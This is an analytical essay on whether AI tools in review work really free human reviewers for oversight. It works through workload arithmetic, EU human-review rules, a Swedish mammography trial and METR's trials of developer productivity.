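# Do AI safety procedures free the human reviewers they promise to free?

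## What a staffing offset is and when it counts as delivered

Human review means that a person checks work before it takes effect, or soon after. Moderators check posts, programmers check one another's code, benefit officers check claims, and staff at AI companies check what their models do in tests and in use. This checking is slow and people who can do it well are scarce, so organisations have begun to hand parts of it to software. They also keep adding new checks, which need staff. In both situations, managers tend to promise that software will take the routine cases and that the people it relieves will move to the difficult ones.

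The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), a UK government guide for officials who write business cases, makes the usual promise that chatbots will answer customers at any hour and staff will get help with the complex queries. When Meta, the owner of Facebook, automated part of its risk review, it said its people would keep the "novel and complex issues". In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, a comment piece that draws on an industry panel, Tate and Yang count "freeing up humans" among the utopian visions of generative AI and think it may be naive.

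Whether a safety procedure frees the reviewers it promises to free is a question about hours of *oversight capacity*, the hours per period that competent people with authority to intervene can spend reviewing at the required depth. An hour adds nothing if the reviewer can't follow the material, or sees the fault but can't stop the launch, and it may add very little if it is spread over two hundred items.

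A *staffing offset* is a claim that a new procedure will free a stated amount of staff time, which will then cover the work of running the procedure or other oversight. The *gross saving* is the review hours that people no longer spend on items the software now handles. The *net saving* is the gross saving minus the new hours the procedure creates for audits, appeals, upkeep and *escalations* (cases the software passes to a person for a decision). *Reallocation* happens when people spend the freed hours on the oversight task named in the promise. If the hours go to job cuts, more output or other work, the result is *diversion*, which can be a good decision but doesn't deliver the oversight that was the reason for approving the change.

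Public accounting rules use similar but not identical terms. HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025) defines gross efficiency as the difference between what a service costs to run now and what it used to cost, and net efficiency as the gross figure less the costs of delivering it. Both measure money, so a department that halves a review team, keeps its results steady and hands back the salaries has made a clear efficiency saving under those rules, even though it has diverted every hour it freed.

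### Four steps from a faster check to more oversight

A staffing offset counts as delivered only if four things happen, each of which depends on the one before:

1. The time per item falls.
2. Total hours fall, even after the organisation counts the new work.
3. Managers can combine the saved hours into posts or shifts that somebody can fill.
4. People work those hours on the oversight task named in the promise.

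In an invented example, twenty reviewers each work 37.5 hours a week and check 150 items at 15 minutes apiece. A new tool cuts each check to 13.5 minutes, which saves 10% of every reviewer's week, or 75 hours across the team. That equals two full-time posts on paper, but the team still has twenty people, each with an extra 45 minutes a day spread over 90-second gaps between items.

Even the 75 hours are a real saving only if the check is still as good as it was. Reviewers can always go faster by reading less, but this leads to *escaped errors*, mistakes that pass every check and are found later or never. For this reason, a saving counts under HM Treasury's *Government Efficiency Framework (GEF) Summary, key definitions and criteria guide* (2025) only if it does not harm performance or outcomes. It must also recur, stand up to audit, and be net of costs and "disbenefits".

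The tool can also create new work. Suppose it sends 4% of the team's 3,000 weekly items back for a second look of fifteen minutes each. That takes 30 hours and reduces the net saving from 75 hours to 45. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Garousi, 2026) calls much of the work that AI adds for software engineers the "oversight burden", meaning the effort to review, validate, repair and integrate what the AI produced. Garousi argues that once the extra effort of checking exceeds the extra time saved in producing, the net gain shrinks and can turn negative. The argument rests on eight sources, seven of them blogs and similar writing by practitioners, so it explains how a saving could vanish but doesn't establish how often one does.

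*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the UK Department for Business and Trade, estimates the gap between gross and net time savings in a three-month trial of Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, with 1,000 licences. Participants kept a diary of how long each task took and their guess at how long it would have taken without the assistant. The evaluation then counted the time as lost if nobody used the output or if people did the task only because they had the tool. This reduced the saving per task from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis, from 1.7 to 0.4 for editing documents, and from 1.6 to 0.3 for reviewing code. Scheduling went from breaking even to a loss of 0.6 hours per task.

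These are self-reports from the 32% of participants who returned a diary, and the code-review figure comes from only seventeen cases. When the department watched a handful of people do set tasks, those with the assistant did spreadsheet analysis more slowly and less well than those without it, which contradicts even the reduced figure in the diaries. The samples were tiny, but a correction that removes most of a saving is hard to dismiss as a minor accounting adjustment.

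The twenty reviewers now save a net 45 hours between them, or 1.2 posts. If every reviewer can take every item, one person comes free, because 705 hours of work remain and nineteen people supply 712.5, which is just enough. If the team instead consists of four language groups of five, each group has about 176 hours of work and four people supply only 150. Each group then still needs its fifth member, so the two posts saved on paper free nobody.

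The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, makes the point more generally in its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026). It warns that a few minutes saved on each of many tasks rarely amount to a usable block of time in the working day, and that such scattered gains don't scale up neatly into savings for a whole organisation. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* nevertheless adds them up, equating the average of 26 minutes a day saved by 20,000 civil servants in a Copilot trial to giving 1,130 people a full year back. The arithmetic is correct, but the time saved was spread across 20,000 people rather than freeing 1,130 of them for a year.

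The same problem arises in public services. New Economy's *Cashability* (2015), written for public service reform in Greater Manchester, examines when a fall in demand lets an organisation spend less. Often the fall has to pass a threshold first. The smallest unit worth closing in a hospital is generally a ward, because a few scattered empty beds leave most of the costs unchanged. New Economy's model therefore treats only 20% of estimated NHS savings as recoverable in the short term and 50% in the long term, compared with 30% and 60% for the police. These percentages are informed assumptions, based on discussions with local partners and experience of earlier programmes.

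Saved time can also be usable in blocks smaller than a whole post. The manager of the twenty reviewers could close the queue for a couple of hours every Friday and put everyone on the difficult cases. That works if the queue can wait, if the difficult cases fit into two hours, and if the people who check routine items have the competence and authority to handle difficult ones. Someone has to arrange for the saved minutes to be combined this way.

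The freed hours also have to reach the right task, and other uses compete for them. The National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026) lists ways an organisation might use freed staff time: cut posts and use the money elsewhere, give existing clients a better service, or clear backlogs and serve more people. It also mentions employment contracts, concern for staff wellbeing, and the fact that people decide for themselves what to do with a spare half hour. Some of the people the Department for Business and Trade interviewed had used their freed time for more strategic work, and others for training sessions or a lunchtime walk.

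Perhaps more often, the freed time goes to more of the original task. New Economy calls this backfilling. Hospitals have a financial incentive to fill an emptied bed with a better-paid operation, and courts may send more people to prison if the number of prisoners falls. Sometimes more output is the aim. The National Audit Office quotes the government's health plan on a London study in which automatic note-taking cut doctors' paperwork time by 51.7% and let each doctor treat 13.4% more patients in a shift. Nobody had promised those hours to oversight, but in a review team the same result would mean more routine approvals and no extra time on the hard cases.

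### Procedures that replace review and procedures that add it

In the cases discussed so far, the new procedure takes over some of the checking. The clearest example is automated first-line review, in which software decides the routine items and people review the escalated ones and perhaps a sample of the rest. The procedure then saves and adds work in the same queue, often for the same team, so anyone with the team's hours from before and after the change can compare the two.

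A new sign-off requirement, by contrast, saves no review time. Suppose a company rules that a senior engineer must approve certain actions by an AI agent before the agent carries them out. The rule takes up senior engineers' hours from the first day, and its supporters justify this by pointing to time saved elsewhere, for instance in writing code. The 75 hours that the invented team saves on paper would be exactly enough for 300 sign-offs a week at fifteen minutes each. But each sign-off needs a particular person with authority at a particular moment, and the saved time is scattered in small pieces across people who may not have that authority.

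The people who save time may not even be in the same profession as those who do the extra checking. Tate and Yang describe how AI drafting tools have reversed the division of work between writers and reviewers. Writers once did about 80% of the work and reviewers 20%, but now reviewers do more than 80%. These figures are estimates from a panel discussion and too rough to rely on exactly. The direction of the change still matters for an offset, because a company that counts writers' saved hours toward more checking may be relying on hours its reviewers never had.

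When a first-line tool performs worse than expected, the organisation can put people back on the queue. It is worse when an offset for a required sign-off frees less time than promised, because senior engineers must still do the sign-offs. They then either approve faster or take time from other reviews, so a safety procedure can reduce total oversight capacity.

### Two baselines for one saving

The next difficulty is working out how much staff time a change saves. In an example from HM Treasury, ten people answer 100 customer queries an hour, and a new IT system lets the same ten answer 150.

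The *prior-staffing baseline* compares current hours with the hours the organisation spent before the change. On this baseline the change saved nothing, because the work took ten people before and still takes ten. The *same-volume baseline* compares current hours with the hours that today's volume would have needed without the change. On this baseline it saved five posts, since 150 queries would have taken fifteen people. Both answers are correct. HM Treasury describes a choice between keeping output the same on a smaller budget and getting more output for the same money, and it classes the second as a "non-cash-releasing" saving. The College of Policing's *Appendix* on types of benefit makes a similar distinction between lower labour costs and avoided costs or saved time.

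This difference matters for oversight because a tool can save hours without freeing any reviewers. Suppose the invented team's queue grows by a tenth, to 3,300 items a week. Reviewing them would take 825 hours, or twenty-two people, without the tool and 775.5 hours with it, including escalations. The manager can truthfully report a saving of almost 50 hours a week. But twenty reviewers supply only 750 hours, so the team is about 25 hours short. It is busier than before it had the tool and cannot spare anyone for the difficult cases.

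Avoiding hiring in this way can still protect existing oversight capacity, since the organisation might otherwise have pulled people off the hard cases to keep the queue down. But this same-volume saving doesn't provide staff for a new task. A promise that people will *move* implies a saving against the prior-staffing baseline, even if the later report uses a different one.

The same-volume figure also depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, which AI makes harder. The National Audit Office warns public bodies to expect surges of online submissions from automated tools. If AI helped cause the extra volume, some of the hours counted as saved by the review software would not have been needed in a world without AI.

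### Which evidence can reach which step

A controlled trial, in which some reviewers get the tool and others don't, is the best way to learn whether the time per item falls, and a careful trial also counts the time spent on checking and rework. But it doesn't show what reviewers do after it ends. Workload models can show how many escalations would cancel a saving, or how large a team must be before the saving frees a whole post, but they can't show that either happened in an actual office.

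Workplace records, such as time stamps and rosters, can establish total hours, and they support both baselines if they go back far enough. They are less useful for showing how thorough a review was. A *substantive review* leaves evidence of examination, such as a written comment, but a *silent approval*, given without comment, may follow ten minutes of thought or none. Surveys record how people say they used their time. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* on the Australian government's Copilot trial, 40% of survey respondents said they had reallocated time to activities such as mentoring, strategic planning and working with stakeholders. That figure doesn't show how many hours they reallocated, and none of those activities is review.

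Company cases and AI laboratories' disclosures mostly describe intentions or the time per item. Government announcements are often no more informative. HM Treasury credits Scout, an AI tool that reads project documents for reviewers, with time savings of about 50% in assurance reviews of major government projects, but that figure doesn't show how many hours were saved or how they were used. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* is more specific about where staff went. At Citizens Advice Scotland, an AI system allowed advisers to move from the contact centre to the frontline, though the framework doesn't give the number of advisers or hours.

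Auditors can check a staffing offset most thoroughly because they can compare budgets and headcounts with the original business case, provided it was written down in enough detail. All 17 main UK departments listed workforce efficiencies in their plans for 2026-27 to 2028-29, but the National Audit Office found that the published plans don't show how the departments arrived at them. Checking whether staff time was reallocated requires a simpler record of the hours people worked on the named oversight task before and after the change.

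## Models of review workload

A review team can keep up only if the work that arrives fits into the hours its reviewers have. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this capacity condition as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each item takes at the required depth, and C is the team's oversight capacity, meaning the reviewer time available at that depth. Naito developed the condition for patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submitting easy. He calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute, since a team with 1,000 hours can't do 1,400 hours of careful work.

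When V × L exceeds C, the team either leaves some items unreviewed or spends less time on each. Either way, it catches a smaller share of the errors. Managers may not notice, because the errors they hear about are mostly the ones reviewers caught. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

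Software that clears routine items leaves fewer for people to review. It usually also raises the average time per remaining item, and the team spends some of its hours maintaining the software.

### Hours after automation

The hours a team needs once software handles the first review are:

*Hours after automation = (escalations × time per escalation) + (audited items × time per audit) + upkeep and appeals*

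Suppose a team reviews 10,000 items a week at six minutes each, which takes 1,000 hours. If new software clears 80% of the items without human review, an optimistic estimate of the gross saving is 800 hours a week.

The remaining 2,000 items are escalations. They take twelve minutes each because they are harder to judge, so the team spends 400 hours on them. It also audits 5% of the cleared items, which is 400 items and 40 hours. Updating the software's rules and answering appeals takes another 60 hours. The total is 500 hours, which leaves a net saving of 500 hours, 300 less than the gross figure.

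Halving the workload is still a very good result, but it depends on the inputs. The whole saving would disappear if escalations took 27 minutes each, if the team had to audit about two thirds of the cleared items, or if the software cleared only 54% of the items while escalations still took twelve minutes. The last case is a little too pessimistic, because software that escalates more items will also escalate some easier ones.

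### Harder cases remain

The 800-hour figure multiplies the number of cleared items by the average review time, which overstates the gross saving whenever the software takes the easy items. Suppose the 2,000 awkward items already took twelve minutes each before the software was introduced. For the average over all 10,000 to be six minutes, the other 8,000 must have taken 4.5 minutes each. People therefore spent only 600 hours, not 800, on the items that the software now clears. The net saving is still 500 hours, because this assumption doesn't change the team's total workload before or after the software was introduced.

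Naito traces the problem to Bainbridge, who observed before generative AI that automation leaves people with the work that suits them least, which is watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. Garousi expects something similar in software teams, where junior engineers would do the first check of AI-written code and senior engineers would spend more time checking whether the parts fit together. If so, the remaining work would fall on senior engineers, who are the hardest to replace.

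Twelve minutes may also be too low an estimate for a reviewer who no longer gets any easy items. Research on "learning to defer" studies systems that either decide a case or hand it to a person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adds the possibility that people's performance changes as their workload builds up. Its system tracks how much work the person has done and keeps the share of cases it hands over between a lower and an upper limit. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most studies in this field pair one model with one person and learn from past data when to hand over a case, and related work often leaves out limits on each reviewer's capacity.

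The burden of an escalation also depends on when it arrives. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models experts with a queue of cases and accounts for waiting as well as review. An escalation that reaches an idle expert takes twelve minutes, but one that arrives behind two hundred others also delays everything after it. The weekly formula leaves out these delays. A team with enough hours for the week could still fall badly behind on a Monday, which is a reason to simulate the queue before launch.

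### Why better software doesn't remove the checking

The formula includes the time people spend on audits and escalations. A 5% audit rate takes little time, but each additional ten percentage points adds 80 hours a week. A manager might buy more accurate software to avoid those extra hours, assuming that half as many errors will need half as much checking.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, presents a model in which that assumption is wrong. Most of the mathematics comes from the theory of search that Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Koopman asked how long to look for something that may not be there, and a reviewer has the same problem with a draft that may contain an error.

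In Lijo's model, a draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/*k*), where *k* is the average time to find one. If *k* is five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors within five minutes and 86% within ten. Repairing an error takes *R* minutes. An error missed in review takes up *c* minutes later, often of somebody else's time.

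Each extra minute of checking is worth less than the one before, because the reviewer has probably already found any error that was there. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later trouble. This gives a checking time of

*t* = *k* × ln(*q*/*q*₀), where *q*₀ = *k*/(*c* − *R*)

Below the error rate *q*₀, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, checking for an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten and dealing with one that goes uncaught takes 600, so *q*₀ is about 0.85%.

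With these numbers, a reviewer should check a draft for 15.8 minutes when 20% of drafts contain an error, 12.3 minutes at 10% and 8.9 minutes at 5%. Each halving of the error rate saves about three and a half minutes, because searching for that long halves the chance that an undiscovered error remains. A draft from software with half the error rate is therefore as likely to contain an undiscovered error as an ordinary draft that someone has already checked for three and a half minutes, so the reviewer can skip only that much checking.

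The 2,000 escalations in the worked example could be drafts of this kind, since they take about twelve minutes each. If better software halved the error rate from 10% to 5%, the team would save about 116 hours of checking a week. A manager who assumed that checking time would also halve would have expected to save 206 hours.

Better software doesn't reduce escaped errors in this model either, as long as the error rate stays above *q*₀. The reviewer checks better drafts less, so the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%. Quality improves only when the software is so good that people should stop checking it, and it takes hundreds of clean audits to show that. Making errors easier to find helps more, because a lower *k* reduces both escaped errors and total cost. Software that shows a reviewer the source of every figure could therefore be worth more than software that gets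 slightly more figures right.

#### Over-trust

A reviewer can also save time by overestimating the software's accuracy. Suppose the true error rate is 10% and the reviewer thinks it is 1%. Checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to less than one, and the reviewer spends less time on repairs because they find fewer errors. Each draft takes about 12 minutes less. But the share of drafts that go out with an error rises from 0.85% to 8.5%, and the extra errors take up an average of 46 minutes per draft later. The organisation therefore loses a net 33.5 minutes per draft, although its time records show a saving of 12.

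Across 2,000 drafts a week, the review team would appear to have freed 409 hours. But about 150 more errors would escape review, and other people would spend some 1,500 hours dealing with them. If the organisation moved the 409 hours to another oversight task, it could report a successful reallocation and still be much worse off.

The general formula for the loss is *k* × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*), where *m* is the factor by which the reviewer underestimates the error rate. Overestimating the rate by the same factor loses less time. A reviewer who thinks the software is ten times worse than it is loses only seven minutes per draft in the same example.

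The model assumes at most one important error per draft, no false alarms, repairs that always work, and a reviewer who knows how much harm a missed error does. The logarithmic rule also depends on the particular search curve, and it failed when Lijo tried two others. But the over-trust result holds for any search curve. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks more or lets fewer errors through than one who knows the rate.

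Lijo's own experiment used AI reviewers, so it isn't direct evidence about people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, and could look up the source of any figure. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it looked up more figures on average as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine or none. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in the average, but it also requires the model to adjust gradually, which the model did not do.

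The over-trust prediction was more accurate. When 30% of the drafts contained an error and Lijo told the model reviewing them that the rate was 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the model knew the true rate. By the time values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes later. This test used only one model, with planted errors and explicit time values, and a tired person with a quota might well check less for different reasons.

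### Growth in volume

So far the team has received 10,000 items every week. In the formula, escalations and audits grow with volume, while upkeep and appeals stay at 60 hours:

| Items per week | Hours without software | Hours with software | Saving, prior-staffing baseline | Saving, same-volume baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| about 21,400 | about 2,140 | about 1,000 | 0 | about 1,140 |
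| 31,000 | 3,100 | 1,424 | −424 | 1,676 |

When volume reaches about 2.1 times its old level, the team needs the same 1,000 hours as it did before it had the software. At 3.1 times, a level of growth found in at least one set of workplace records, it needs 1,424 hours. A team that still has 1,000 hours can then give each task only 70% of the time it should get, which cuts a twelve-minute escalation to about eight and a half minutes. Compared with the hours the same volume would take without the software, the saving is more than three times what it was at the old volume, but no reviewer is free to move to other work.

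These figures slightly overstate the saving because they hold appeals fixed at 60 hours. If appeal hours also grew with volume, the saving relative to the prior-staffing baseline would disappear when volume doubled.

How soon this happens depends on the growth rate. At 30% a year, the example team reaches 2.1 times its old volume in just under three years, and at 15% it takes almost five and a half. Naito proves that a workload growing by a constant percentage will eventually exceed a capacity growing by a constant number of hours. A one-off saving only postpones this. At 30% growth, doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the workload delays it by 11.4. Limits on how much each person may submit can delay it longer because they reduce the growth.

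The argument holds only if the number of items to review keeps growing, which is plausible where AI helps people produce them. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. The argument doesn't apply to a hospital department that uses AI to help read its own patients' scans, because the number of patients limits the number of scans. The time per item may also grow, but this is less certain, and Naito reports results for the case in which it doesn't.

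### Savings that don't combine

Even with steady volume, minimum staffing can prevent a team from releasing much of the net saving of 500 hours. Suppose the team has to keep one reviewer on duty at all times in each of five languages. That takes five times 168 hours, or 840 hours a week, even if hardly anything arrives. The team can therefore release only 160 of its original 1,000 hours. Reviewers spend the other 340 hours of the net saving waiting for items.

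Reviewers can use waiting time for harder work if that work tolerates interruptions. A reviewer could read background documents for a difficult case between routine items, but could hardly run an investigation that way. The formula for hours after automation doesn't account for waiting time or interruptions, so the minimum staffing of each queue needs a separate calculation.

### Legal duties that keep a person in place

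The law sometimes sets a minimum for human review. The European Union's *Digital Services Act*, which has applied since 17 February 2024 (earlier for some designated services), lets users of online platforms complain about moderation decisions. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and forbids them to rely on automated means alone.

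How many hours this takes is disputed. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that staff must supervise the complaint system but need not look at every complaint. They point to Recital 58 of the Act, where the words "subject to human review" refer to the systems. They would rather have experts examine representative samples, with a thorough human review when someone loses a whole account. Their case rests partly on workload, since YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in one quarter. If one removal in a thousand led to a complaint, and each complaint took a person three minutes, complaints about comments alone would take 58,000 hours a quarter, or about 120 full-time reviewers.

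On this reading, a platform could automate most complaints and keep a smaller, better-trained staff. If a court instead required a person for each complaint, appeals work would grow with the number of automated decisions, and the workload formula could no longer include it as a small constant. Griffin and Stallman think requiring a person for each complaint would mostly produce rubber-stamping. That may be true, but a manager planning a staffing offset still has to consider that a court may adopt the stricter reading.

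Article 14 of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Article 26(2) requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The articles don't generally require a person to check every decision, so an organisation may be able to reduce the hours spent on review, but it can't move its last competent reviewer to other work.

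The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. Article 14(5) forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some police, migration, border and asylum uses where the law considers this disproportionate. If all 10,000 weekly items in the worked example were matches that somebody wanted to act on, two six-minute checks of each would take 2,000 hours a week, and software alone couldn't confirm any of the matches.

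The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones these duties, set out in Articles 14 and 26, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product rules in Annex I. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, gives employment screening and credit scoring as examples of the Annex III uses and medical devices as an example of the products. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

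An organisation that introduces automated credit scoring in October 2026 could therefore move its reviewers elsewhere and need some of them back fourteen months later. Anyone who counts the reviewers' hours as a permanent saving in a business case has to show either that the system will remain exempt or that enough people will stay to oversee it.

### Diversion

The workload formula gives the hours a manager could move but has no term for where they go. If the 500 hours in the earlier example do combine into posts, they make up a little over thirteen at 37.5 hours a week. Suppose the finance department cuts eight of those posts, which removes 300 hours, and the manager uses another 120 to answer routine cases faster. That leaves 80 hours for the difficult cases, which is 16% of the net saving and 10% of the 800 hours originally promised.

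Cutting posts on the basis of the gross saving of 800 hours is more dangerous. Twenty-one posts supply 787.5 hours, so the organisation could cut all twenty-one before the software starts. The team would then have 212.5 hours for work that needs 500. It would have no time for the difficult cases and could not review the escalations properly, so the organisation would have less oversight capacity than it had under the old arrangement.

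### What it would take to deliver the offset in full

The software would free all 800 hours if escalated cases took no longer than the old average and audits, upkeep and appeals took no time. The second condition is hardly realistic, so the software would have to make up for the 100 hours those tasks take by speeding up the cases it escalates, perhaps with a good summary of the evidence. Reviewers would then have to finish each escalated case in three minutes instead of twelve, without checking less carefully.

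Volume would also have to stay near 10,000 items, or the organisation would have to hire as fast as the work grows. The saved hours would have to combine into shifts, and no law could require people to stay on the old task. Managers would have to keep the posts and assign them to the promised oversight, and the people in them would need the competence and authority to do it.

Some of these conditions are quite plausible in particular places. A department with a fixed caseload can avoid the growth problem, and a team with one shared queue and no night shift may have little trouble combining its hours. If somebody has done enough audits to establish that the software makes errors too rarely to be worth checking, most of the review time is freed.

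A promise to free 500 hours a week is much safer than a promise of 800 because it already allows for harder cases and checking, but the saving can still shrink quickly. If volume grows by half, the team needs 720 hours a week, only 280 fewer than under the prior staffing. If only half of those 280 hours can be combined into usable shifts, and managers divert half of those shifts to other work, reviewers gain 70 hours a week for difficult cases.

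## Controlled trials of AI in review work

A workload model's accuracy depends on its guesses about how long people take and how many errors they miss. Controlled trials can replace some of those guesses with measurements. Researchers randomly choose which cases or workers get the software, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the software and not to easier cases or better staff.

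### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that software can take over part of a review without letting more errors through comes from breast screening. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, though very few of the women have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could make the second reading unnecessary in most cases.

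*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software first rated the risk of cancer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms, two read the high-risk ones, and the radiologists used the software to support their decisions.

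The review article *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader and that the reading workload fell by 44.3%. The figures are consistent, since dropping the second reader from 90 of every 100 examinations removes 90 of 200 readings, or 45%.

Radiologists didn't find fewer cancers as a result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. This interim difference just missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. A later analysis, which an expert panel cites in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without.

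Some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't prove that fewer are missed. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. This rate is close to a count of the errors that get past review. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was meant to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. It didn't establish a decrease, although the cancer news site ecancer reported that AI support "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. Screening with AI caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared healthy women just as often.

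If one woman's examination counts as the item, MASAI is therefore strong evidence for the first of the four steps from a faster check to more oversight. The 44% comes from radiologists doing fewer readings, and AI may not make each reading quicker. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a study in which radiologists were more accurate with AI but took about two and a half minutes per reading with or without it.

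The same kind of software can also add work. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI was a third reader alongside two radiologists. Any mammogram it scored above a set risk level went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

### From readings to hours

MASAI measured workload by the number of readings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that a reading in the Norwegian screening programme takes a radiologist 41 seconds on average, and often much less. If the 44% reduction held for the whole Swedish trial, radiologists avoided roughly 47,000 readings. At a generous one minute each, that is about 780 hours over twenty months.

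Hovda and colleagues did a similar calculation for all of Norway, where 16 breast centres have 70.7 radiologist positions between them. They assumed that AI would replace one of the two readers for every mammogram, allowed a minute per reading, and counted a position as 180 seven-hour days a year. On these assumptions, reading takes up 6.5 positions, and halving it would save about 3.3, or less than 5% of the radiologists' total work. The saving is small because radiologists spend most of their time on other tasks, such as examining women who have symptoms.

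Even the largest of the 16 centres would save only about 0.35 of a post. This matters less than it did for the twenty reviewers in the earlier example, because radiologists already divide their week between several kinds of work. The average centre would gain about 37 working days a year, which sensible scheduling could turn into most of a day each week for other work.

Extra recalls could easily use up the time saved. When a mammogram looks suspicious, the woman comes back for an assessment that takes a radiologist about an hour, as long as 60 readings. Norway recalls 3.2% of the women it screens, and on the Norwegian figures the whole saving would disappear if that rate rose to about 4.9%. In MASAI's interim results, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. A proportional increase in Norway would use up about 0.6 of the 3.3 positions saved. Hovda and colleagues also warn that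 local validation and quality checks often fall to radiologists and medical physicists, who are already scarce.

We can't tell from a count of readings what the Swedish radiologists did with the time they saved. The MASAI researchers think the results could justify using AI particularly where health workers are in short supply, ecancer reports. A clinic with vacancies would probably use the saved time to keep up with its existing mammograms, which wouldn't free anyone for harder cases. The trial's design also didn't give difficult mammograms more human readers, since the high-risk ones got two, the same as every mammogram in the control group.

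### Developers who thought they were faster

A trial of programmers gave a much less favourable result, which the participants misjudged. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 developers recruited had worked on their own software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

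Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

These developers were writing code rather than working as dedicated reviewers, but AI turned part of their work into review. Screen recordings show that they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Other programmers reviewed most of the finished code, and Becker and colleagues judged its quality to be similar with and without AI. Lijo re-analysed the data and found that developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on corrections after that review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't. The difference could easily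 be chance, but it gives no sign that AI made their work slower but better.

Lijo's re-analysis also shows that total hours, which managers need for planning staffing, rose by 24%. The 19% is the proportional change on a typical task in the same data. Because developers did each task only once, either with AI or without, the results are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

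The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at around 0.6, so they had a good idea of which tasks would be long, but they misjudged the effect of the tool. If the twenty reviewers in the earlier example made the same mistake, their manager would think that 150 of their 750 weekly hours were free, when the queue would actually take over 140 hours more than before. Reassigning those 150 hours to another oversight task would leave the team almost 300 hours short.

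The slowdown result is now out of date, because the tools date from the first half of 2025. In August of that year, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

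METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which tend to be the tasks where AI helps most. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long any one task took. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much faster.

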